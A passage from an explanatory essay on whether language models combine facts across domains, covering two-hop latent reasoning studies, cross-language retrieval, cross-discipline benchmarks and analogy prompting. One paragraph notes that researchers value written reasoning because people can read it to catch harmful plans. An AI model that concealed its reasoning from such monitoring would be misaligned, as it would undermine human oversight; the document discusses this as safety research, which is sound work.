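The invented facts might have failed to combine because the models learned them in fine-tuning, which may store facts differently from pre-training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). They extended the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li had invented, giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's closest friend.

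A model that answered 97 percent of the one-hop questions correctly got about 1 percent of the two-hop ones right. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million weights made no difference. All the facts were of the same kind and came from the same kind of document, so this is another failure within a single domain.

The researchers then added joined facts to the pre-training data for some of the people. Some of these texts gave a fact about a person's friend without naming the friend, while others also named the friend. With the best mixture of formats, the model correctly answered 76 percent of the two-hop questions about people in these texts, though it had not seen those questions in fine-tuning. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent with all nine formats. Texts that always named the friend didn't help even with the people they described. Karmim and colleagues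 conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people rather than a general method of joining facts.

In the wave experiments, by contrast, practice with one kind of sum helped models with others. The prompts in those experiments contained examples to work from, but here the model had to retrieve both facts from its weights. Practice at joining facts about some people apparently doesn't change how the model stores facts about others.

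### Looking up the second fact too late

Different layers of a transformer can hold different facts. To answer a two-hop question directly, the model therefore has to find the bridge early enough for a later layer to look up the second fact. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed that models often find the bridge only after the layers that hold the second fact have run.

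Researchers tested models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families, all now superseded, on questions about real people, places and works. To find out what a hidden state represented, they copied it into another prompt that made the model describe it. At the point where the question finishes describing the bridge, such as the end of "the performer of Imagine", they could read the bridge (here, John Lennon) in 41 to 78 percent of cases, usually in early layers. The final answer typically appeared later, at the last token of the question.

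In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first became readable, on average, at about layer 9 when the model answered correctly and at about layer 12 when it answered wrongly. The wrong answers all came from questions where the model could state both facts separately.

To test whether the delay caused the errors, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one at the same position, and let the model continue, so that it could use the layers in between again. Depending on the model and the token, 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers became correct for at least one choice of layers. This is good evidence that the model often had the information it needed, but not at a layer where it could use it. The figures overstate how reliably the method works, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of later and earlier layers and only one pair had to work.

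Looking up the first fact too late doesn't fully explain the failure with invented couples. If each fact were equally likely to be in any layer, the first would come before the second about half the time, so a model limited only by their order should get about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on who was married to whom, and layers 12 to 24 on where the spouses were born. The model still performed at about chance on direct two-hop questions. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge didn't help either, because the model learned to do so only for the couples whose two-hop questions it had practised.

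They suggest that the model may represent the bridge in two forms that don't match. It learns "Hay" as an output when the input is about Russ, and as an input when the output is Showing. An internal state that helps the model produce the word "Hay" may not help it look up facts about Hay. Writing the word solves this because "Hay" then re-enters the network as an ordinary input token. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that the model did better on half-invented questions. This may be because a well-known bridge like Scala has appeared many times in both roles, but nobody has confirmed this.

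A related failure involves only one fact. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Owain Evans described fine-tuning models on facts about made-up celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a particular film. The models could say who Barrington was, but when asked who had directed the film, they gave her name no more probability than a random name. A model can therefore learn a fact in one direction without being able to recall it in the other. This failure doesn't involve a change of domain, since the question uses the same fact in the same kind of language.

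The idea that models resolve one hop after another also seems too simple for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two older models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with up to four hops. In two-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the bridge became readable at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10, in line with the earlier findings. In four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at about layer 4, before the first bridge at layer 6, which could not happen if the model worked out each hop strictly in order.

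Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely associated facts at once, and later layers select among them. On this account, a model may pick an answer partly because it is associated with words in the question, as in the example about Scarlett Johansson. Such associations don't always lead to the right answer. Among questions where Llama knew every separate fact or had answered both the whole chain and its parts correctly, it failed 41 percent of two-hop questions and 59 percent of four-hop questions.

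### A city in 25,225 hints

However, models can combine information from thousands of separate documents if it all points to one hidden fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether a model could infer dangerous knowledge that developers had removed from its training data if the remaining documents hinted at it. In *Connecting the Dots*, they tested this with harmless facts.

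In one task, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers gave each a meaningless name, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, 5,045 for each city. Each document gave the distance or direction from one of these cities to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no single document identified the hidden city. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

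The model then had to name the cities with no chain of thought and none of the distances in the prompt, and it was correct 56 percent of the time. When asked which food people eat in the city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it assigned the correct answer an average probability of 57 percent. The training documents contained only geography, so the model must have connected the unnamed city with what it already knew about food.

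This result is compatible with the one from the invented couples, though they look opposed, because the two tasks require different things. In the talk, Evans distinguished two ways a model can combine facts without writing out its reasoning. It can retrieve them one after another when it answers, or combine them during training and store the conclusion. Training on distances to City 50337 encourages the second. Treating the city as Paris improves the model's prediction of every distance, so each document pushes the weights in the same direction. With the invented couples, learning that Hay was born in Showing doesn't improve any prediction about Russ until someone asks the two-hop question.

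The researchers found some evidence that the model combined the facts during training. When they put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, it essentially failed to identify the cities. Since it couldn't work out a city from distances in its prompt, the fine-tuned model probably hadn't done so by recalling the distances when asked.

Combining several hidden facts was harder. In another task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, such as adding 14, from examples of inputs and outputs, and could often state a function's definition. The researchers gave it practice combining eight of the functions, then tested it on the others. Although every fact was about arithmetic, the model was again weaker at chaining. It beat the baseline by 20 percent when adding or subtracting functions, but by only 6 percent when applying one function to the result of another.

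Treutlein, Evans and colleagues described the ability as unreliable, especially for complex hidden facts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. Evans, Balesni and Korbak first released a later paper in November 2024 as "The Two-Hop Curse", a title that emphasised the failure. In the revised version, they conclude that models are "undeniably capable" of joining two facts internally, but leave open how this ability changes with model size. They also warn that models can seem able to chain facts when they have only memorised an association, or seem unable to because an artificial experiment differs too much from normal training.

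Balesni and colleagues cared about the difference because, if models had to write down even two-step reasoning, people could check for harmful plans by reading it. They now think researchers should test such monitoring directly, on agents doing realistic tasks, instead of relying on two-hop questions.

### Newer models without written reasoning

The gap has narrowed since these experiments. In January 2026, Greenblatt tested newer models on chains of real facts that were unlikely to appear together (*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*). Many of the questions join unrelated fields. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the most common answer to a given type of question would be right less than 5 percent of the time.

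GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two newer models. In the columns marked "filler", the numbers from 1 to 300 appeared between the question and the model's answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
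| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. With written reasoning (chain of thought), Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8 percent of all the questions correctly, and it recalled 99.7 percent of the separate facts. Chain of thought therefore removed nearly all of the difficulty, even when questions combined facts from chemistry and literature.

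The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated the chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the results at slightly under 10 percent.

Counting to 300 as filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but it adds no layers and, unlike a chain of thought, can't carry an intermediate answer back to the first layer. The improvement therefore suggests that a shortage of layers isn't the only limit. The extra positions may help the model retrieve the facts. Retrieval seems to be a large part of the problem, since Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the problem and included tables of all the facts it might need.

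Greenblatt also separated chaining from combining. In one set of questions, the model had to retrieve two facts independently, such as an element's atomic number and a composer's age at death, and add them. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 85.1 percent of the sums of atomic numbers and ages right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 91.5 percent. In a harder set, the model had to add two numbers and then name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Opus 4.5 got only 7.3 percent of these right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 36.0 percent.

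This comparison is the best evidence here against confinement as the main cause. Adding an atomic number to someone's age at death requires knowledge from two unrelated fields, and both models could do it at once. Opus 4.5 did much worse when it had to use the sum to look up another fact. The harder set didn't use atomic numbers in its sums, but that slight difference is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

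### Documents in different languages

Another way to separate two facts is to put them in different languages. This might be a harder test than separating them by academic subject, because Armstrong and colleagues found neurons that strongly favoured one language or computer code but none that strongly favoured one group of subjects. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (January 2026), Meng, Mohammed and Monz tested models on two-hop questions whose facts were in two documents, sometimes in different languages. The first document identified the bridge and the second contained the answer.

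Both documents were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to remember either fact. The researchers also removed any question that the models could answer with a document missing, so memorised knowledge was not enough. They translated the rest from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and scored answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one.

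On average across the tested models, changing the language of the first document lowered the score by 0.83 points, while changing the language of the second lowered it by 8.49 points. The second drop ranged from 2.79 points for Gemma-3-27B to 13.43 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The table shows Gemma's scores averaged over questions in all five languages.

| First document | Second document | F1 |
|---|---|---|
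| Same language as question | Same language as question | 44.9 |
| Different | Same language as question | 45.2 |
| Same language as question | Different | 42.1 |
| Different | Different | 43.0 |

Changing the language of one document did harm only when it was the second document. This suggests that joining facts across languages is not the main problem, because changing either document leaves one in the question's language and one in another. The second document contains the answer, which the model has to find in one language and give in another. Some of the lost points came from answers in the wrong language, especially for questions in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Meng and colleagues attribute most of the loss to faulty reasoning, because wrong facts and imprecise answers were the most common errors. But a model that misread the second document could make the same errors.

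The researchers also asked Gemma the two parts of each question separately. Among the questions it got wrong as a whole, Gemma answered both parts correctly in 3 to 18 percent of cases when all the text was in one language, depending on the language, and in 5 to 11 percent when the languages were mixed. Mixing languages therefore didn't increase the share of errors that came from failing to combine known facts.

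Gemma also sometimes got the whole question right after failing to identify the bridge. This happened in up to a third of its correct answers to Chinese questions with mixed-language documents. The first document still affected these answers, so the model used information from it without being able to state the bridge when asked.

Writing out the steps helped even when both documents were in the prompt. On questions where Gemma answered both parts correctly but got the combined question wrong, giving it the two sub-questions in order raised its average score from 7.16 to 39.77. Asking it to think step by step helped less. The sub-questions came with the dataset, so the larger gain shows what a model can do when it doesn't have to work out the steps itself.

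### Domain inference or storage?

The simpler explanation for most of these failures is that a model stores facts in a form it can't easily chain in one pass through its layers. Unlike confinement, this explanation predicts the failures that researchers found within a single domain, using invented couples and invented biographies. It also explains why a model can add facts from two fields but can't use the result to look up a third, and why writing down the intermediate fact usually solves the problem. A chain of thought could also help a confined model change domains, but the models needed to write out their reasoning even for Russ and Hay, who belong to the same saga.

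Confinement might still make some failures worse. None of these studies compared chains within a field with equally difficult chains across fields. Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which three-hop questions Gemini 3 Pro got right or wrong, but he looked at only a few examples and wasn't testing for an effect of domain.

If a model must answer immediately, comparing how well it combines facts from near and distant fields would not show whether it infers a domain. Facts from near fields more often appear in the same document, so the model can learn direct associations between them. Its immediate answers should therefore be worse for distant fields even if it never infers a domain. Falling scores on questions that mix several disciplines could have the same cause. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing questions whose facts may have appeared together, as Yang and colleagues did,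 or by letting the model reason in writing.

A cleaner test could adapt the half-invented questions. Researchers would teach a model which drug each invented patient took, using hospital records for some patients and court filings for others. After checking that the model had learned this, they would ask it about a known property of each patient's drug. The chain of facts would be the same for both groups, so lower accuracy for patients from court filings would mean that the domain was interfering with the chaining. Equal accuracy would mean that the difficulty came from chaining alone.

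Models that can reason in writing now have little trouble chaining two known facts. But a two-hop question specifies which facts to connect, so success on such questions doesn't show that a model will notice, without being told, that pharmacology is relevant in the example of the widow's lawyer.

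## Benchmarks that mix academic disciplines

In most real questions that span two fields, the model has to work out which facts to connect. Several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) now include such questions, and models usually score lower on them than on single-discipline questions. The synthesis claim predicts lower scores, but errors also compound when a question has more parts, so scores would fall even if models had no special trouble combining fields.

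### How far scores should fall anyway

Suppose a model gets the pharmacology and legal halves of the lawyer's question right 70 percent of the time each. If its errors on the two halves are independent, it gets both right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time. With three such parts, it gets them all right 34 percent of the time, and with four, 24 percent. Accuracy on the whole question could therefore fall this much as the number of domains rose from one to four, even if combining domains had no effect on accuracy on each part.

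Errors may also be correlated, for instance because a confusing description of the case affects both halves. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the two halves, and ρ is the correlation between getting one right and getting the other right, then

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With 70 percent on each half and a correlation of 0.3, the model gets both right about 55 percent of the time.

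A model can get both halves right and still fail to join them. If joining succeeds with probability c, a model with independent errors scores p₁ × p₂ × c. Models have failed to join facts even within one field, as with the invented couples, so a value of c below 1 isn't evidence of a domain effect. The synthesis claim requires c to be lower across fields than within one. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on every half, 44 percent on two-part questions within law, and 35 percent on questions that combine law with pharmacology. Then c is about 0.90 within law and 0.71 across the two fields, so crossing fields makes joining about 20 percent less likely to succeed. Comparing 35 percent with 70 percent would wrongly suggest that crossing fields had halved the model's accuracy.

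### How XDomainBench works

Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed *XDomainBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, to measure what happens as questions draw on more domains. It contains 8,598 conversations of about six questions each. Its 20 domains include medicine, law, music and sports, and each conversation covers one to four of them.

The team started with 14,823 questions from existing collections, such as MMLU and the trivia set TriviaQA. They used a language model to turn each domain's questions into vectors, averaged the vectors, and combined domains whose averages were close together. This produced 24 pairs of domains, 10 sets of three and 8 sets of four.

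A language model then wrote new questions for each session. Its instructions gave the domains, a target difficulty, and a weight for each domain, such as 55 percent for one and 45 percent for the other. Three models estimated the difficulty and weights of each question, and the model that wrote the question rewrote it if either was too far from the target. Each later question had to continue the topic of the earlier ones.

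Models also supplied the reference answers. For multiple-choice questions, three models voted on the correct option. For the rest, the team kept three reference answers and discarded questions on which the models disagreed widely. Six doctoral students inspected half of the material and found problems in 0.4 percent of it. The team used these problems to screen the other half.

The researchers tested 14 models. The prompt contained the session's domains, the conversation so far, and an instruction to give only the final answer, without any reasoning. The models could not search the web or use other tools. For most questions, the main score was recall, the share of words in the reference answer, excluding common words, that also appeared in the model's answer. A session counted as a success if its average recall was at least 50 percent. As a check, other models judged whether each answer was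 correct.

The first two results columns below are for the six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions with fixed answers. The last two show the averages over all models and the rated difficulty of the first question in a session, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Domains | Session success, large models (%) | Recall, large models (%) | Judged correct, all models (%) | Difficulty |
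|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7 | 28.8 | 37.1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 28.1 | 25.8 | 33.0 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 0.55 |

### Does the fall come from combining domains?

Only the large models' recall fits Gong and colleagues' description of these results as a "reasoning collapse" that accelerates as domains are added. It falls slightly faster with each domain. Session success fell by 11.6 points, 10.6 of them with the second domain, and was slightly higher with four domains than with three. The share of answers judged correct fell by about 4 points with each of the second and third domains and by 2.2 with the fourth.

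Difficulty follows a similar pattern, and most of the increase comes when a second domain is added. The researchers treat this as part of the effect of combining domains, but the results can't separate that effect from ordinary sources of difficulty, such as a larger number of steps.

The scoring also raises doubts. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, succeeded in 74.6 percent of single-domain sessions and 49.4 percent of four-domain ones. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, succeeded in 42.5 and 26.9 percent. The researchers credit Mixtral's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. A simpler explanation is that recall favours long answers, which are more likely to contain the right words. On single-domain questions, Mixtral's recall was 56.4 percent and GPT-5.2's was 30.8 percent, but their F1 scores, which penalise extra words, were almost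 equal at 22.4 and 22.0. Length can't fully explain the gap, though, because Mixtral also had a much higher F1 score with four domains.

Length doesn't affect multiple-choice scores, but accuracy across all models fell from 31.8 percent with one domain to 15.2 percent with four, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The models may have ignored the required format, or the answer key may contain many errors. The low score matters because multiple choice accounts for about 60 percent of the fall in average recall across question types. On reasoning questions, recall fell only from 37.5 to 32.9 percent. On factual questions, it was 24.5 percent with one domain, 24.4 percent with two and 17.7 percent with four.

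Scores were very low even within some single domains. In mathematics, average recall was 6.9 percent, although most of the original questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school problems. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, solves about 90 percent of GSM8K when it can write out its reasoning. The new questions may have been harder than the originals, but the ban on written reasoning probably lowered scores too.

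In a separate comparison, Gong and colleagues used only the first question of each session, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect the results. For each of 24 pairs of domains, they compared recall on a question combining both domains with the average recall on separate questions from each. Overall, recall was 19.6 percent on separate questions and 16.3 percent on combined ones. But an average is the wrong baseline for a question that needs both fields. If a model had a 20 percent chance of getting each half right and its errors were independent, it would get both right 4 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates doesn't give an exact baseline either, because recall gives partial credit, but the comparison is not evidence of a shortfall beyond what independent errors would cause.

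The paper is also inconsistent about where these first questions came from. It first says they were sampled directly from single-domain collections, in which case they might not combine domains at all. Elsewhere it says a model wrote a new cross-domain question, and an appendix adds that this question combined one item from each domain.

Recall was higher on combined questions than on separate ones for six of the 24 pairs. For biology and medicine, it rose from 34.1 to 48.6 percent. This fits the prediction that confinement is mild for fields that often appear in the same documents. But biology and chemistry also often appear together, and their recall fell from 29.0 to 20.2 percent.

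### Similar fields and "domain confusion"

XDomainBench provides little evidence about distant fields, because the team chose domains for their similarity. The most distant pairs it combines are fields such as psychology and engineering. Law, mathematics and computer science appear only in single-domain sessions, so the benchmark doesn't test law with medicine, or more distant pairs such as contract law and number theory.

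Some questions may hardly have needed a second domain. The team compared the intended and estimated weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they match, and accepted a question if the divergence was at most 0.30. If the team used natural logarithms, as the paper does for a related measure, a question intended to draw equally on two domains would pass even if it drew entirely on one, because the divergence would be 0.22. The average divergence in the finished benchmark was 0.118, which for two domains is about the divergence between an even split and a split of 92 to 8. The estimates are rough because they partly rely on counting keywords, so the true weights may have been closer to the targets.

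Gong and colleagues list domain confusion, along with accumulating errors and sudden breaks in reasoning, as one of three ways in which sessions go wrong. They define it as a mismatch between the domains a model relies on and those the question should require. Answering a question about law and medicine using only law would look like confinement. The paper cites an appendix for its detection rules, but that appendix contains only rules for classifying and checking sessions. Domain confusion would also be hard to detect in these answers, because a single letter or short phrase doesn't show which field a model relied on.

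The prompt lists the domains, so the benchmark is a weak test of domain inference. A model that infers a source from the prompt has good reason to expect one that knows every field on the list. If the model still does badly, it more likely never learned a source with the right combination of knowledge, or found the question hard for another reason, than inferred the wrong domain.

### Newer models on laboratory science

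The models tested in XDomainBench are now well behind the best, but newer models also score lower on questions that span disciplines. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Researchers in these fields wrote the questions from published papers and their own experiments, and the models had to interpret evidence such as spectra, microscope images and gels.

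Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, 54.9 percent. Averaged over all 28 models, accuracy was 38.6 percent on the 602 questions from one discipline and 32.0 percent on the 514 questions that spanned two or three. The team also counted how many of 17 narrower subfields each question involved. Accuracy was 39.5 percent with one subfield, 39.3 percent with two, 32.7 percent with three and 30.5 percent with four. It was 42.1 percent with five, but only nine questions had that many.

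Adding a second subfield made almost no difference here, whereas adding a second domain caused most of the fall in session success in XDomainBench. The results don't contradict each other, because subfields are narrower than domains, but neither suggests that performance falls steadily with each added field. Han and colleagues point out that the number of labels isn't separated from other sources of difficulty. A question with four labels may also involve more images or more steps.

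Their analysis of errors suggests that much of the difficulty did not come from combining fields. The most common cause was imprecise reading of images, which accounted for a median of 33.4 percent of each model's errors. The next, at 21.5 percent, was relying on familiar knowledge when the image showed something else. One would expect this second error from a model that continues a question the way a typical text in the field would, but it can also occur in questions from a single field. Missing facts were probably not the main problem for the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, because web search raised its score by only 1.2 points.

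### What a better benchmark would control

Neither benchmark compares questions that span fields with equally hard questions from one field. Abdaljalil and colleagues' matched science problems suggest a way to do this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second problem in each pair, and three models then rated whether the two problems had matching logic, drew on separate knowledge, were equally difficult and were complete. About half of the 429 candidate pairs passed. Two experts rated a sample of 50 candidates and agreed with the models fairly well.

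Each of those problems covers only one science, but the same method could produce two-part problems with both parts from pharmacology, both from law, or one from each. Asking the model each part separately would give p₁ and p₂ and let researchers estimate c within and across fields. If c is the same in both cases, combining fields is no harder than combining parts from one field.

To test the simulator view in particular, researchers would also need to compare pairs of fields that often appear in the same documents with pairs that rarely do. They could find both kinds by counting in an open training dataset. They would also write each question once in the language of one field and once in neutral language, without naming the fields it needs. If confinement causes the shortfall, the shortfall should be larger for rare pairs and smaller for questions in neutral language. Testing the same models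 with and without written reasoning would help distinguish confinement from trouble chaining steps together.

The questions would also need reliable answers and a score that doesn't depend on length. Even then, one benchmark may not be enough. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that the reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but scored 24.7 points lower than GPT-4o-mini on the matched problems.

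### Worked examples from another field

Another way to test whether a model can apply knowledge from one field to another is to put worked examples from the first field in its prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tried this with six sets of problems: one of school mathematics, four of different kinds of logic problem, and one of reasoning puzzles from the law school admission test. For each test question, a program searched another set for similar problems and added them to the prompt with their solutions.

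The table shows, in percentage points, how much the examples changed the accuracy of three sizes of Gemma 3 on LogicalDeduction, one of the logic sets. The program chose the examples by similarity of meaning.

| Source of examples | 4 billion weights | 12 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (logic) | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| FOLIO (logic) | −2.3 | +4.7 | +8.3 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
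| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |

The largest model gained the most, even from mathematics examples. In the other direction, logic examples changed its score on school mathematics by at most half a point, but it already solved about 93 percent of those problems. Mathematics examples lowered its score on the law school puzzles by about one point.

Badly chosen examples did more harm, especially to the smallest model. When the program chose LogicalDeduction examples by shared words, that model's accuracy on ProntoQA fell from 93.0 to 65.4 percent. Small changes may be noise, because the model's score on LogicalDeduction without examples ranged from about 56 to 63 percent across comparisons.

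In *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues chose examples by comparing the activity of neurons that supposedly behave alike in both fields. The rule as printed can't select any neurons. It requires a neuron's average activity in the two fields to be either both above or both below its overall average, but the overall average always lies between the two field averages. The method they ran must therefore have been somewhat different.

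Nine models received two examples each in tests of transfer between school mathematics and two of the logic sets. Average accuracy was 0.4 to 2.0 points higher than with no examples. The largest single gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 56.3 to 63.3 percent on FOLIO with mathematics examples. A rival method that adds written explanations to the examples lowered average accuracy for seven of the nine models. FOLIO has only 204 test problems, so a gain of 3 points means about six more correct answers.

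*CoDA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, calls the gains from such examples modest and changes the model's hidden states instead. The researchers trained a small add-on network to make the hidden state after a question resemble the state the model has when it also sees a worked solution, and to make hidden states from the two fields resemble each other. They report improvements of up to 12.3 percent on the new field, without using any worked solutions from it. This suggests that differences between the fields' hidden states can limit transfer, although training a model to behave as if it had seen a solution might help for other reasons.

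These results count against the strictest form of confinement, because a solution in one subject can improve a model's reasoning in another. But the examples may have helped partly by showing the model how to lay out an argument. Arithmetic problems and logic puzzles also need little specialist knowledge, and reusing a pattern of deduction is easier than knowing which facts about a drug matter to a negligence claim.

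### Asking for analogies

Generating research ideas is closer to what the lawyer needs, because the model has to decide which other field is relevant. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for solutions to 50 research problems, such as predicting how proteins fold. They compared a prompt that asked only for a solution, one that asked for a solution from another field, and one that first asked for an analogy.

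To build an analogy, the language model listed the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then found a problem in another field with similar relations. For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug into healthy tissue resembles an underground tank that leaks chemicals into groundwater. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads and is gradually carried away. The language model then used the analogy to propose a method from the other field, in this case a computer model of groundwater pollution.

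Another model compared the proposals with existing research and judged whether they were novel. The table shows the percentage that it judged novel.

| Model | Plain request | Another field | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8 | 27.2 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 | 37.9 | 68.8 |

Human judges found the analogy-based proposal more novel than one from the "another field" prompt 78 percent of the time, and considered the analogy-based proposals reasonable 67 percent of the time. The analogy-based proposals were also more varied. The Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a collection contains, was 5.8 for 150 proposals per problem with the plain request, 8.3 with the request for another field, and about 16 with analogies.

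The models must already have known about groundwater modelling, and the analogy prompt led them to use it. This fits the idea that a plain request normally confines them to the problem's own field. But a plain request doesn't ask for novelty, and the standard method may be the best answer. When asked for solutions from another field, the models also kept returning to the same few fields. The Vendi score for the fields was 2.8, compared with 2.6 for the plain request. Confinement to the original field can't explain this, because the models had been told to leave it. A general preference for the most likely answers, which post-training may strengthen, explains it better. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes ways to measure the variety of fields in a model's analogies.

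Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration*, gave models more help in finding a relevant field. Their system, Idea-Catalyst, breaks a research problem into questions, searches the field's papers to find which questions remain open, and rewrites those without the field's jargon. For example, "How should an AI system decide when to defer to a person?" becomes a question about when to exercise control and when to withhold it. The system then searches distant fields, such as psychology, for work on the general question and uses what it finds to propose ideas for the original problem. On average, this raised novelty ratings by 21 percent and insight ratings by 16 percent.

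Removing the jargon also removes domain cues, so the improvement is consistent with confinement. But the system also retrieves papers from other fields, which could help even a model that ignored the cues. Researchers could separate these two effects by running the same search with the jargon left in. Kargupta and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which language models drew on other disciplines more readily than human researchers did, but often superficially. If those comparisons are right, models have more trouble using another field well than thinking of it.

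Ratings of novelty and insight don't show whether an idea works. Shen and colleagues also implemented analogy-based proposals for four biomedical problems. One made predictions of how cells respond to interventions nearly 13 times better on some measures, and another set records on two datasets about short strands of DNA or RNA. Some of the borrowed methods are therefore useful, but four chosen problems can't show how often such methods work. Mathematics allows a stricter test of ideas that join distant fields, as some recent AI proofs do, because a proof is either correct or not.

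## Proofs and ideas that join distant fields

At the start of 2025 there were no such proofs to study. Language models had learned from the literature of nearly every field, but hardly anyone could name an important connection between fields that a model had made first.

### The puzzle in 2025

Cole Wyeth, who thought language models could not do original research, wrote that they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Demski asked for counterexamples and offered a secondhand one. A chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work asked a language model, which explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed the problem. The chemist looked for the idea online and couldn't find it, so the model may have worked it out from loosely related chemistry.

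Commenters replied with better-known cases, but these had weaknesses too. Google's AI co-scientist proposed a hypothesis that matched a research team's unpublished finding, but one commenter reported that the team had published a related result and given it to the system. Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a new result in combinatorics by having a model write millions of programs, but the model was only one part of a larger search.

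Later that year the essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggested that models lacked insights partly because they never searched for them. A person's mind wanders between tasks and sometimes links two things that seemed unrelated, whereas a language model runs only when someone gives it a task. Gwern proposed a background process that picks two random items from a store of facts and has a model search for a non-obvious link between them. A model given a second prompt then rates the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas go back into the store, where they can form new pairs. Nearly all pairs would be worthless, so Gwern guessed that the process might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

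Models seem to have had some ability to combine distant ideas but seldom used it. Gwern thought that they came close to real insight when people gave them the right hints, and the analogy prompts that Shen and colleagues tested later had a similar effect. If models could not combine distant ideas, giving them the right two would not have helped.

Starting from a specific problem makes the search much smaller. A store of 10,000 ideas contains about 50 million pairs, but a model with a problem to solve only needs to compare that problem with each of the 10,000 ideas. In mathematics, the model can also test an idea by trying to turn it into a proof.

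### Points one unit apart

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős got more pairs from the same grid by counting points a longer distance apart. Mathematicians can write the point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and they call it a Gaussian integer if a and b are whole numbers. Its squared distance from zero is a² + b², so Erdős needed a number that is a sum of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². With changes of sign and order, these two sums give every point far enough from the edge of the grid 16 neighbours at a distance of √65. Shrinking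 the grid by a factor of √65 turns all these distances into 1.

The 16 neighbours come from factorisation. Neither 5 nor 13 is prime among the Gaussian integers, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair gives four products with a squared length of 65, and multiplying each by 1, −1, i or −i gives 16. Every further prime that splits in this way doubles the number of neighbours.

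| Primes used | Squared distance | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 5, 13 | 65 | 16 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 1,105 | 32 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 32,045 | 64 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 | 1,185,665 | 128 |

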